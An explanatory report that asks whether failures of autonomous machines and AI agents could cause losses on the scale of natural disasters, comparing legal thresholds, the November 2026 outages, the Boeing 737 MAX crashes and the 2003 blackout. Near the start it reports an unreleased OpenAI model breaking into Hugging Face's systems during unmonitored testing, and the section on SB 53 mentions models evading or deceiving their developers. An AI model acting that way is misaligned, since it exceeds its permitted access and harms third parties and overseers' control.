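# Can failures of autonomous machines cause damage on the scale of natural disasters?

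## What would count as a catastrophic failure of an autonomous machine?

An autonomous machine acts without step-by-step human direction. It fails catastrophically when it does something its operators did not intend and great loss of life or property follows. Autonomous machines, and simpler automatic ones, help to run aircraft, power grids, factories, weapons and cloud services (rented computers that run much of the world's business software). AI agents, a more recent addition, are AI models that pursue tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or other programs. Some now act on live computer networks.

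Engineers have long investigated machine failures, usually one aircraft or one plant at a time. A less familiar question is whether a single failure could kill as many people or cost as much as a major earthquake or hurricane. People who debate this question often use the same words to mean different things. "Catastrophic" can mean fifty casualties in a statute and ten million deaths in an academic definition. Press reports also attribute some failures of ordinary software to "AI".

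### Software, automation and autonomy

A payroll program is plain software that calculates each employee's pay when a clerk runs it. Its mistakes can be expensive, but the clerk has to approve the payments before any money is paid.

An automated system follows fixed rules without a person acting at each step. When a passenger presses a button in a lift, for example, the motor, brakes and doors go through a sequence that an engineer wrote in advance. An autonomous system selects its own actions from what it senses or infers, within a task people gave it. A robot vacuum cleaner assigned to clean the living room builds its own map and picks its own way round a chair that no engineer knew about.

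The boundary between machines that follow fixed rules and machines that select their own actions is gradual. California's main AI safety statute describes an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and a modern car may hold its speed by a fixed rule while it steers by inference from a camera. The distinction still matters when judging evidence. If a bad software update stopped ten thousand lifts, that would be good evidence about the danger of relying on one supplier, but weak evidence about machines that select their own actions, because the lifts did not select theirs.

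### Failure, misuse and attack

From here on, a failure means harmful behaviour that a machine's operators did not intend. A camera drone that loses its position signal and drops onto a crowd has failed. It has not failed if its owner flies it into the crowd on purpose, which is misuse, or if a stranger takes over the radio link and flies it there, which is an attack.

Real events can combine attack and failure. An attacker may get in through a design fault, which may also determine how far the damage spreads. The attacker's intention still makes the event an attack, so it does not belong in a count of failures, although it can show how much harm a compromised machine can do.

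AI agents make it harder to tell failures from attacks, because an agent can do something that looks exactly like an attack without being asked to. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in counts as a failure of an autonomous system because OpenAI did not intend it.

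### Counting deaths and money

Disaster statistics include both economic loss, which is the estimated total cost to society, and insured loss, which is the part that insurers pay. Insured loss is usually much smaller, by an amount that depends on who owned the damaged property. The German reinsurer Munich Re, which keeps one of the standard disaster databases, put the economic loss from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 at about $53 billion, of which about $40 billion was insured. For the earthquakes that struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023, its figures were about $50 billion and $5.5 billion. Comparing the two disasters by insured loss would make the fires seem seven times as costly, although the economic losses were nearly equal.

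Estimates of economic loss also depend on what is counted. Turkey's government put the burden of the same earthquakes on its own economy at about $104 billion, twice Munich Re's figure for both countries, because it counted emergency spending and lost income as well as ruined buildings. This choice matters for machine failures because a flood mostly destroys property, whereas a failed payment network stops people from trading but destroys almost nothing. Leaving out lost business will make most machine failures look trivial, but counting every delayed sale as a lost sale will exaggerate the damage, since many customers come back the next day.

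Counting deaths raises a similar problem. The official toll of the Los Angeles fires was about 30 people, nearly all of whom died in or near the flames. In a 2025 letter to the medical journal *JAMA*, Eugenio Paglino, Rafeya Raquib and Andrew Stokes compared all deaths recorded in Los Angeles County between 5 January and 1 February with the number expected without the fires, based on earlier years. They found 6,371 deaths against an expected 5,931, a difference of 440 "excess deaths". Smoke and interrupted medical care kill people whose death certificates do not mention a fire. A long power cut can also kill indirectly, so a count of people whom a machine struck or crushed will miss part of the toll. But the expected number of deaths is itself an estimate, and in a large population the excess deaths from a small event are hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation.

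### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators and AI companies have had to choose numbers for machine-made disaster, and their choices differ widely.

The lowest line with legal force comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations.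 The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause mainly concerns misuse. The other two also cover failures, and the legislature cited "both malicious uses and malfunctions" as the concern in its findings. But the definition's conditions exclude most machines. An airliner's flight computer or a grid controller could kill thousands of people and still fall outside SB 53, because neither is a frontier model. The definition's number is useful as a yardstick only when applied without those conditions.

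The statute requires developers to report much smaller events. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any loss of control of a frontier model that causes a death or bodily injury. Even if no one is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's future counts of "critical safety incidents" may therefore include very small events, and a rise in those counts would not by itself mean that disasters are becoming more common.

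New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same threshold as California's SB 53. When the governor first signed it in December 2025, the threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 changed this to California's more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53's own threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The figure of 50 is a drafting choice and shouldn't be read as a finding about risk.

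OpenAI uses two different thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, covers "severe harm", defined in a footnote as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the California statute and European Union rules, includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the *Preparedness Framework* may use different definitions. The financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least a hundred, so the meaning of a statement that an OpenAI model poses no "severe" risk depends on which document the speaker is using.

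The higher threshold may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still classified models under the framework and linked to the April 2025 revision. In November, OpenAI rated another new model "Critical" under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

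A definition from philosophy sets a much higher threshold than any of these. In their introduction to the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not be a global catastrophe, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would be. They deliberately did not set an exact threshold between the two.

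### A scale with three steps

The table lists these thresholds alongside some well-documented natural disasters, in order of deaths. Economic and insured losses for the disasters are Munich Re's estimates, in the prices of the time. The death tolls are also Munich Re's, except those for Los Angeles. The bold rows are the three steps of the scale used in later comparisons.

| Event or threshold | Deaths | Economic loss | Insured loss |
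|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | about 30 direct; 440 excess | $53 billion | $40 billion |
| **Severe incident** (the size in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | more than 50, counting serious injuries | more than $1 billion | – |
| **Major disaster** | more than 1,000 | more than $100 billion | – |
| "Severe harm" (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*) | thousands, counting grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | – |
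| All natural disasters worldwide, 2025 | about 17,200 | $224 billion | $108 billion |
| Turkey–Syria earthquakes, 2023 | about 58,000 | $50 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | about 220,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| **Global catastrophe** (Bostrom and Ćirković) | about 10 million | about $10 trillion | – |

An event reaches a step if it meets that step's threshold in either lives or money. The lowest step uses the thresholds in SB 53 but applies them to any machine and widens "damage" to mean economic loss. The statute covers damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible, and it is doubtful whether a day of lost sales would qualify.

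The middle step is a working threshold, with no basis in law, for events that most people would compare to a great earthquake or hurricane. It sits somewhat below OpenAI's "severe harm". Its cost test is strict enough that neither the tsunami nor the earthquakes pass it on Munich Re's figures, and both count as major disasters because of the number of people they killed. The Los Angeles fires pass neither the cost test nor the death test, even with excess deaths included, so they remain a severe incident. Only a handful of natural events have cost more than $100 billion, including Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami of 2011. A machine failure costing $100 billion would equal almost half of the world's losses from natural disasters in 2025.

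In money, each step is a hundred times the one below, but in lives the middle step is only 20 times the lowest, and a global catastrophe is 10,000 times the middle one. A failure could therefore far exceed the threshold for a major disaster and still fall far short of a global catastrophe. The 2004 tsunami, the deadliest event in the table, would have to happen about 45 times to kill 10 million people. Evidence that machines can cause major disasters would do almost nothing to settle whether they can cause a global catastrophe.

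Human extinction lies beyond the scale, and the arguments for and against AI causing it need separate treatment. Ten million people are about 0.12 percent of the world's population. An argument for extinction also has to explain how the harm would reach isolated and well-protected groups, why it would continue after societies had broken down, and why the survivors could not recover. A large death toll does not establish any of these. The term "catastrophic risk" has sometimes covered both large death tolls and extinction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 forerunner of the present policy, included existential risk under that term, while the 2025 definition of severe harm does not mention it.

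### How much of a disaster belongs to the machine

A machine may start a disaster, make one worse, or fail to stop one. If a bad sensor reading opens a dam's automatic gates on a dry day and people drown downstream, the machine started the disaster and its failure caused every death. If the river is already in flood and the gates open too far, the failure caused only the additional deaths. Suppose the flood alone would have killed 600 people, but 1,300 die. Newspapers will report a major disaster with 1,300 dead, but the failure counts as a severe incident because it caused 700 of those deaths.

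In the remaining case, the gates failed to hold back the water for the six hours they should have while people left the valley. The machine here was a barrier, which is anything that can stop a fault or hazard from becoming harm, such as a manual fallback or a shut-off. The failure's share is the number of people who would have got out in those six hours. Investigators can't observe that number, so they have to estimate it, and two honest estimates may differ by hundreds.

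SB 53 does not require this subtraction. Its test is whether the model "materially contributed", a phrase the act does not define, and the full 1,300 could be attributed to a model that meets it. OpenAI's test is whether the outcome is "net new", meaning that no one could have brought it about at that scale, or for that cost, with the tools of 2021 and without frontier AI. This is closer to the subtraction in the dam example, but OpenAI uses it to decide which dangers to prepare for, not to assign responsibility afterwards. The two tests can give opposite results for the same event, because a model may contribute materially to something people could already do without it.

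Whether a failure counts as catastrophic also depends on what counts as a single event. SB 53 uses the phrase "a single incident" but does not define it. A fleet of driverless cars that killed one person a day in unrelated crashes would kill 365 people in a year, but on an ordinary reading it would never come near the threshold. If one faulty update made the same cars crash on the same morning, the deaths would plausibly count as a single severe incident. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many machines fail together because they share a fault, a supplier or an update.

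## How do the costs of machine failures compare with those of natural disasters?

In an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Prashanth Gangu (2018) wrote that the risks from "intelligent devices" would "soon surpass the magnitude of those associated with natural disasters". He was referring to the sensors and AI software that manufacturers were building into cars, refrigerators, industrial robots and safety systems. He cited Munich Re's estimate that natural disasters cost the world $330 billion in 2017, but gave no matching figure for the devices and no date for "soon". He feared a worldwide shutdown that would spread through suppliers and customers and cost more than property insurers could pay.

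Gangu compared the possible size of one machine failure with a whole year of natural disasters. Yearly totals and single events give different answers, so it helps to compare them separately.

One published yearly total seems to prove him right. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, surveyed 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies. *Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime* (Hathi, 2026) reports that downtime costs those companies a combined $600 billion a year. Munich Re put the cost of all natural disasters in 2025 at $224 billion. About 30 percent of the downtime events had a cybersecurity cause, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), and many of those were presumably attacks. If costs are proportional to the number of events, the remaining downtime still cost about $420 billion.

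The comparison is weaker than it looks. The lost revenue that companies reported includes sales that were only delayed and sales that went to a competitor, which just moved money from one company to another. Splunk also sells a remedy for downtime, so it has a reason to prefer high figures. And the total, which averages $300 million per company, adds up interruptions throughout the year, most of them in ordinary networks and software. It is evidence that routine computer trouble is expensive, but judging whether one failure can match an earthquake requires looking at single events. Several large ones happened in November 2026.

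### The outages of November 2026

Late in the morning of 12 November 2026, New York time, people in many countries lost access to Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and the Teams chat and meeting program. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, and Microsoft declared it resolved early on 14 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect on its gateway servers, which pass users' connections to the email system. Engineers had introduced the defect in July with a fix for those servers. As a Microsoft executive explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the company released the fix gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because the test machines had fewer processor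 cores than the newer servers, where it was most severe.

Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway capacity was offline, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateways about 15 hours earlier, and North American use reached its daily peak. Some servers froze under this load, and the system automatically sent their connections to other servers, which also froze. More than 80 percent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A separate fault disabled the safeguards that should have confined the problem to one part of the network. When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed those servers again.

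The outage was a cascading failure in an automated system. The machines that shifted the load followed fixed rules that made the outage worse, because the designers had not expected healthy servers to fail the same way. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and any involvement of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

The effects on users were widespread but mostly mild. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, and one American company postponed its quarterly results call by four days. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Microsoft's servers queued the undelivered messages and sent them later, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026).

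On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country for about five hours after a problem with a contractor's newly installed router. Early the next week, customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble using their accounts. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, lost the use of an internal network for classified messages.

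### Hurried patches for flaws found by AI

Companies and government agencies now use AI models to search their own software for security flaws. They expect attackers to use similar models, so they are under pressure to fix, or patch, each flaw quickly. The number of patches has grown as a result. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* count cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

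A patch can break programs that depend on the software it changes, so engineers normally test it before installation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff no longer always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and because attackers can exploit a known flaw during testing.

There is good evidence that such patches caused the banks' November outages, weaker evidence for the NSA's and none for Microsoft's. Three unnamed people told *The Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately informed members of Congress that rushed fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc's outlet did not verify that report. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team separately told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the banking and NSA outages. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian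 Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time AI security patching for the recent banking failures, as Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

Moynihan's statement carries the most weight because he made it on the record and runs one of the affected banks, but he also had a motive to blame the outages on diligent security work rather than poor engineering. JPMorgan Chase attributed its problems to software errors, and the NSA attributed its problems to planned maintenance, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026). Both explanations are compatible with a bad patch, since a patch can contain a software error and installing one is maintenance, although "planned" fits poorly with an account of engineers rushing.

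The Microsoft defect arrived in a fix, but Microsoft has not linked that fix to a flaw found by AI, and engineers spent weeks releasing it. The known facts about the FAA stoppage concern a router. The headline of *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) covers "the massive outages" as a group, which goes further than the evidence supports. The article gives the narrower explanation about system updates and quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin as "98 percent" certain that the events were not a cyberattack.

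In the outages that patches caused, AI models had found the flaws, people decided how fast to fix them, and ordinary software failed. No AI system shut down a bank, but the models' discoveries multiplied the number of changes that engineers had to make at once. Those changes also prevent some break-ins, which offsets some of the cost of the outages. Steinhauer compares the work to closing a cracked bridge for repair, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies work through the accumulated flaws, which would make this cause of outages temporary.

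### Anderson Economic Group's comparison

A month after the outages, Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, concluded that technology disruptions now cause larger economic losses than labour strikes and even major natural disasters. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) gives the consultancy's main figures. The Microsoft outage cost employers and users about $7 billion worldwide, and the FAA stoppage cost $1.9 billion. American losses from both totalled $6.1 billion. Anderson ranked November 2026 as the second-costliest month of the century. It put the direct cost of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada at nearly $10.7 billion in today's prices.

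The method behind the FAA figure is fairly clear. According to Mathews (2026), in *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*, Anderson's analysts counted delayed and cancelled flights over four days and subtracted the usual daily numbers, much as epidemiologists calculate excess deaths. They then estimated what the extra disruption cost passengers:

| Passengers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
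| Rebooked after a cancellation (lost time, hotels, meals and local transport) | $1.3 billion |
| Gave up the trip | at least $240 million |
| On delayed flights | $378 million |

The total excludes the airlines' losses. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that the four largest US airlines lost about $345 million before tax, according to The Business Times' *Top four US airlines could face US$345 million hit*. Adding the two figures gives roughly $2.2 billion, though this may count some losses twice where an airline refunded an abandoned trip.

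Anderson's broader claim is harder to assess because CBS News doesn't name the natural disasters in the comparison. Its summary of the finding covers cyberattacks as well as software faults, so part of the total falls outside this report's definition of failure. A rough comparison is possible with the United States, which had 27 weather and climate disasters in 2024 that each cost at least $1 billion. Together they caused about $182.7 billion in damage, according to official figures that the software company Conexiom quotes. The average was $6.8 billion, close to Anderson's worldwide figure for the Microsoft outage. Two hurricanes accounted for much of the total, so most of the 27 disasters cost less than the outage.

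The CBS News headline's phrase "more than many natural disasters" is therefore defensible if it refers to storms and floods of ordinary size. The phrase "even major natural disasters" is not defensible under the definition of a major disaster set out earlier, because the Los Angeles fires cost more than seven times Anderson's estimate for Microsoft and were still too small to qualify.

Cost estimates for machine failures and natural disasters also cover different losses. Figures for hurricane damage are "basically" figures for insurable losses, the meteorologist Ryan Maue told Fortune (2026), and nobody reimburses people for time lost to bad weather. Anderson's FAA estimate, by contrast, consists largely of lost time. Disaster totals would be higher if they included the value of the hours people spend stuck at home in a snowstorm or queuing for fuel after a hurricane. The Turkish government's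 earthquake estimate was higher because it included lost income.

### Why estimates for one outage differ

Kovrr, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, put the economic loss from the Microsoft outage at $16 billion, more than double Anderson's $7 billion. Its figure is for lost productivity, according to ECO's *Microsoft e FAA*. Any estimate of this kind multiplies four quantities:

loss = users affected × hours each user lost × value of an hour × share of the work never made up

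Nobody measured the last three during the outage, and small differences in them can change the total by billions of dollars. Anderson assumed that about 420 million people were affected, so $7 billion is about $17 per person and $16 billion is about $38. If an hour of an average user's time is worth, for illustration, $30, the two totals correspond to 33 and 76 minutes of lost work per person. Both are believable for someone without email for a day, and a later audit is unlikely to settle which is closer to the truth.

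The number of affected users is also uncertain. Lebanon24's *خسائر تتجاوز 7 مليارات دولار بسبب عطل مايكروسوفت.. من يتحمل التعويضات؟* reports that Microsoft 365 has about 430 million users, so Anderson counted nearly all of them, although many had only partial or intermittent trouble. That would make $7 billion too high. But the same article says Anderson's preliminary estimate could have risen once effects on production and supply chains were included. This may explain part of the gap with Kovrr.

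Estimates of the insured loss are much lower and differ even more in proportion. CyberCube, another risk-modelling company, expected insurers to pay less than $100 million and gave $350 million as a cautious upper limit. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports an estimate of $300 million to $500 million from the ratings agency Morningstar DBRS. Kovrr's central estimate was $700 million, with a range from $300 million to $1.4 billion. (Howard attributes the $700 million to the insurance broker Acrisure; ECO attributes it to Kovrr.) Despite the gap between their main figures, CyberCube's and Kovrr's estimates overlap between $300 million and $350 million.

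Insurance covers little of an outage for three main reasons. Many policies pay for interrupted business only if the policyholder has added cover for accidental failures at an outside supplier. They also include a waiting period, commonly eight to 12 hours, before any loss counts. The severe part of the Microsoft outage lasted longer, about 18 hours, but for a New York company that lost its email at 11:20 a.m., a 12-hour waiting period would have ended at 11:20 p.m., when few of its staff were working. Finally, policies typically compensate for lost income, whereas most users lost time and found other ways to communicate.

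Kovrr and CyberCube therefore disagree mainly about how many companies had the right cover and lost income that they could document. Claims will eventually show how many did, but not which estimate of the economic loss was right, because most of the people who lost time have nobody to claim from. Even Kovrr's estimate of the insured loss is only about 4 percent of its estimate of the economic loss, whereas the insured share for the Los Angeles fires was about 75 percent.

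### The costliest outages

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurer of cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, including $1.9 billion in healthcare and $1.4 billion in banking (Snider, *CrowdStrike Outage Drained $5.4 Billion From Fortune 500*, 2024). Parametrix told Reuters that the worldwide loss could be $15 billion (Semafor, *CrowdStrike’s IT outage costs companies over $5B*, 2024). Estimates of the insured loss ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion (Fortune, 2024).

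In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider of cloud computing, disrupted about 70,000 organisations. CyberCube expected insurers to pay between $38 million and $581 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). Moody's mean estimate for the United States alone was $22 million. Ali's *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage* attributes that figure partly to waiting periods.

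The table ranks these outages by their highest economic estimate. It covers services that many organisations share, so it excludes faulty products such as the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose costs built up over years of grounding and compensation.

| Outage | Economic loss | Insured loss | Deaths | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | $7 billion (Anderson) to $16 billion (Kovrr) | under $100 million to $700 million | no toll established | automated system |
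| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion for large US companies; perhaps $15 billion worldwide | $300 million to $1.5 billion | no toll established | ordinary software |
| North American blackout, 2003 | $10.7 billion in today's prices | – | see the next section | automated system with human controllers |
| FAA ground stop, 2026 | $1.9 billion for passengers; $345 million for four airlines | – | no toll established | network equipment |
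| AWS, 2025 | – | $38 million to $581 million | no toll established | automated system |

The first four are severe incidents by cost, since each exceeds $1 billion. Their highest estimates total about $44 billion, less than the $53 billion cost of the Los Angeles fires alone. None of the five began with a machine that selected its own actions. The largest outages so far have come from conventional software and equipment that very many people depended on at once, whereas Gangu expected the great losses to come from intelligent devices.

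### Lost hours and destroyed homes

A dollar of lost working time counts the same in these tables as a dollar of destroyed housing, but the two do different amounts of harm. On Kovrr's figure, about 13,000 Microsoft users together lost as much as a $500,000 house is worth. Each of those users had an annoying day, while a family that loses such a house may need years to recover, even with insurance.

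People can also make up some of the lost time. Someone who cannot send an invoice on Thursday can send it on Saturday, and the customer still pays. If users made up half of the work they missed, a $16 billion loss of working hours would shrink to $8 billion. Rebuilding a burned house brings no such saving, because the rebuilding is itself the cost. Some lost time cannot be made up, however, as when a stranded passenger misses a wedding. The owner of an Australian company that makes shower screens said she lost at least 30,000 Australian dollars in a day because she could not take orders or pass them to suppliers but still had to pay her staff, according to Al Bayan's *مليارات الدولارات خسائر محتملة من عطل «مايكروسوفت» العالمي*. She also expected the backlog to delay later deliveries.

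Counting deaths widens the difference further. Munich Re's $50 billion figure for the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria doesn't include a value for the lives of the 58,000 people who died. Counting each life at even $1 million would more than double the total. The same adjustment wouldn't change the Microsoft estimates unless investigators found that the outage had caused deaths.

In money alone, the largest outage still falls well short of a major disaster. Kovrr's $16 billion is about a sixth of the $100 billion threshold, and Anderson's $7 billion is about a fourteenth. The loss is also less than 5 percent of the yearly total that Gangu used for comparison. At Kovrr's daily rate, Microsoft 365 would have had to stay down for about six days to reach $100 billion, and at Anderson's for about two weeks. But the daily loss would fall as companies moved to other email services and telephones,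 then rise again for those that could not bill customers or pay wages and began to run out of cash.

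## How many people could a failed machine kill?

The outages of November 2026 cost billions of dollars, but investigators have not established that anyone died because of them. Machines that fly aircraft, fill reservoirs or run power grids can kill people when they fail, so their past failures are a better guide to how many people could die.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover. The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

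The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to change how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing loses lift if it is too steep. When the angle appeared too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them, so a false high reading from that sensor could activate it repeatedly for as long as the reading lasted.

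The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air aircraft. Its readings were wrong by 21 degrees and nobody noticed (Keneally, 2019, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*). MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day, 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people.

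On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX with no known technical problems began to give false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

An FAA official later wrote that Boeing had presented MCAS as "autonomous to the pilot", meaning that it acted without the pilot's command. MCAS was an automated system in the terms used here, because it applied a fixed rule to one measurement without selecting anything.

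Boeing and the FAA relied on the pilots to keep a malfunction from causing a crash. FAA guidance expected a pilot to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA or with airlines. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know the software existed.

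After the first crash, FAA staff forecast that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. This forecast of about one crash every two years assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. The actual crash rate was far higher, with two crashes in the first 22 months of passenger service, when airlines had at most 387 of the aircraft.

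China, Britain, France and several other countries responded to the second crash by grounding the fleet within two days. The FAA waited until 13 March, when Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the Ethiopian wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to activate.

All 387 aircraft had the same defect. If every one had crashed with passengers aboard, at the average of 173 deaths per crash, about 67,000 people would have died. But the defect caused a crash only when a sensor on the same aircraft also failed, so the crashes came months apart and people had time to compare them and ground the fleet. If something had triggered the defect on every aircraft at once, the grounding would have come too late.

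Each crash was a severe incident on its own, but together they killed far fewer than 1,000 people. In January 2020 Boeing estimated its own costs at $18.6 billion, more than Kovrr's estimate for the whole Microsoft outage.

### The silent alarm in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost electricity. The trouble started in the Ohio control room of a utility called FirstEnergy, where a computer system alerted operators when a line or other equipment needed attention. The last valid alarm came at about 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The alarm software then stalled, and the operators didn't know because the system had no alarm for that failure.

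The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that two processes in the software gained permission to change the same data at the same moment, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the timing of the two processes, which in this case had to match to within milliseconds. The software had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing, and engineers at its manufacturer, GE Energy, needed about eight weeks to find it.

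Unprocessed data then piled up, and the main server failed at 14:41. The system automatically moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

Over the next hour, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. People at neighbouring organisations phoned to warn FirstEnergy's operators, who discounted the warnings because their own out-of-date information looked normal. Soon after 16:00, the failures cascaded across the region. Some areas had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

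The alarm software was an automated system acting as a barrier, and its failure did not cause any line to touch a tree. The task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor training, poor communication and overgrown trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability council, NERC, goes further. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and traces the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. Still, about an hour passed between the loss of the first of those three lines and the wider collapse, and working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act in that time. How much of the blackout can be attributed to the software depends on what they would have done.

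The blackout's death toll is better known than its cause might suggest, at least for New York City. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, estimated the city's excess deaths from its records for 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends:

| Type of death | Increase during the blackout | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 122 percent | 28 to 287 percent |
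| Non-accidental | 25 percent | 12 to 41 percent |

Anderson and Bell estimated a total of about 90 excess deaths. They also checked whether the blackout had only brought forward deaths that would have happened a few days later. If so, deaths should have dropped below normal afterwards, but they stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists the researchers' proposed explanations, including stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and possibly heat and air pollution.

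New York had about 8 million of the 50 million people affected. If the death rate had been the same elsewhere, about 560 people would have died in total. That estimate is probably too high, because few other places depend so much on lifts and subways.

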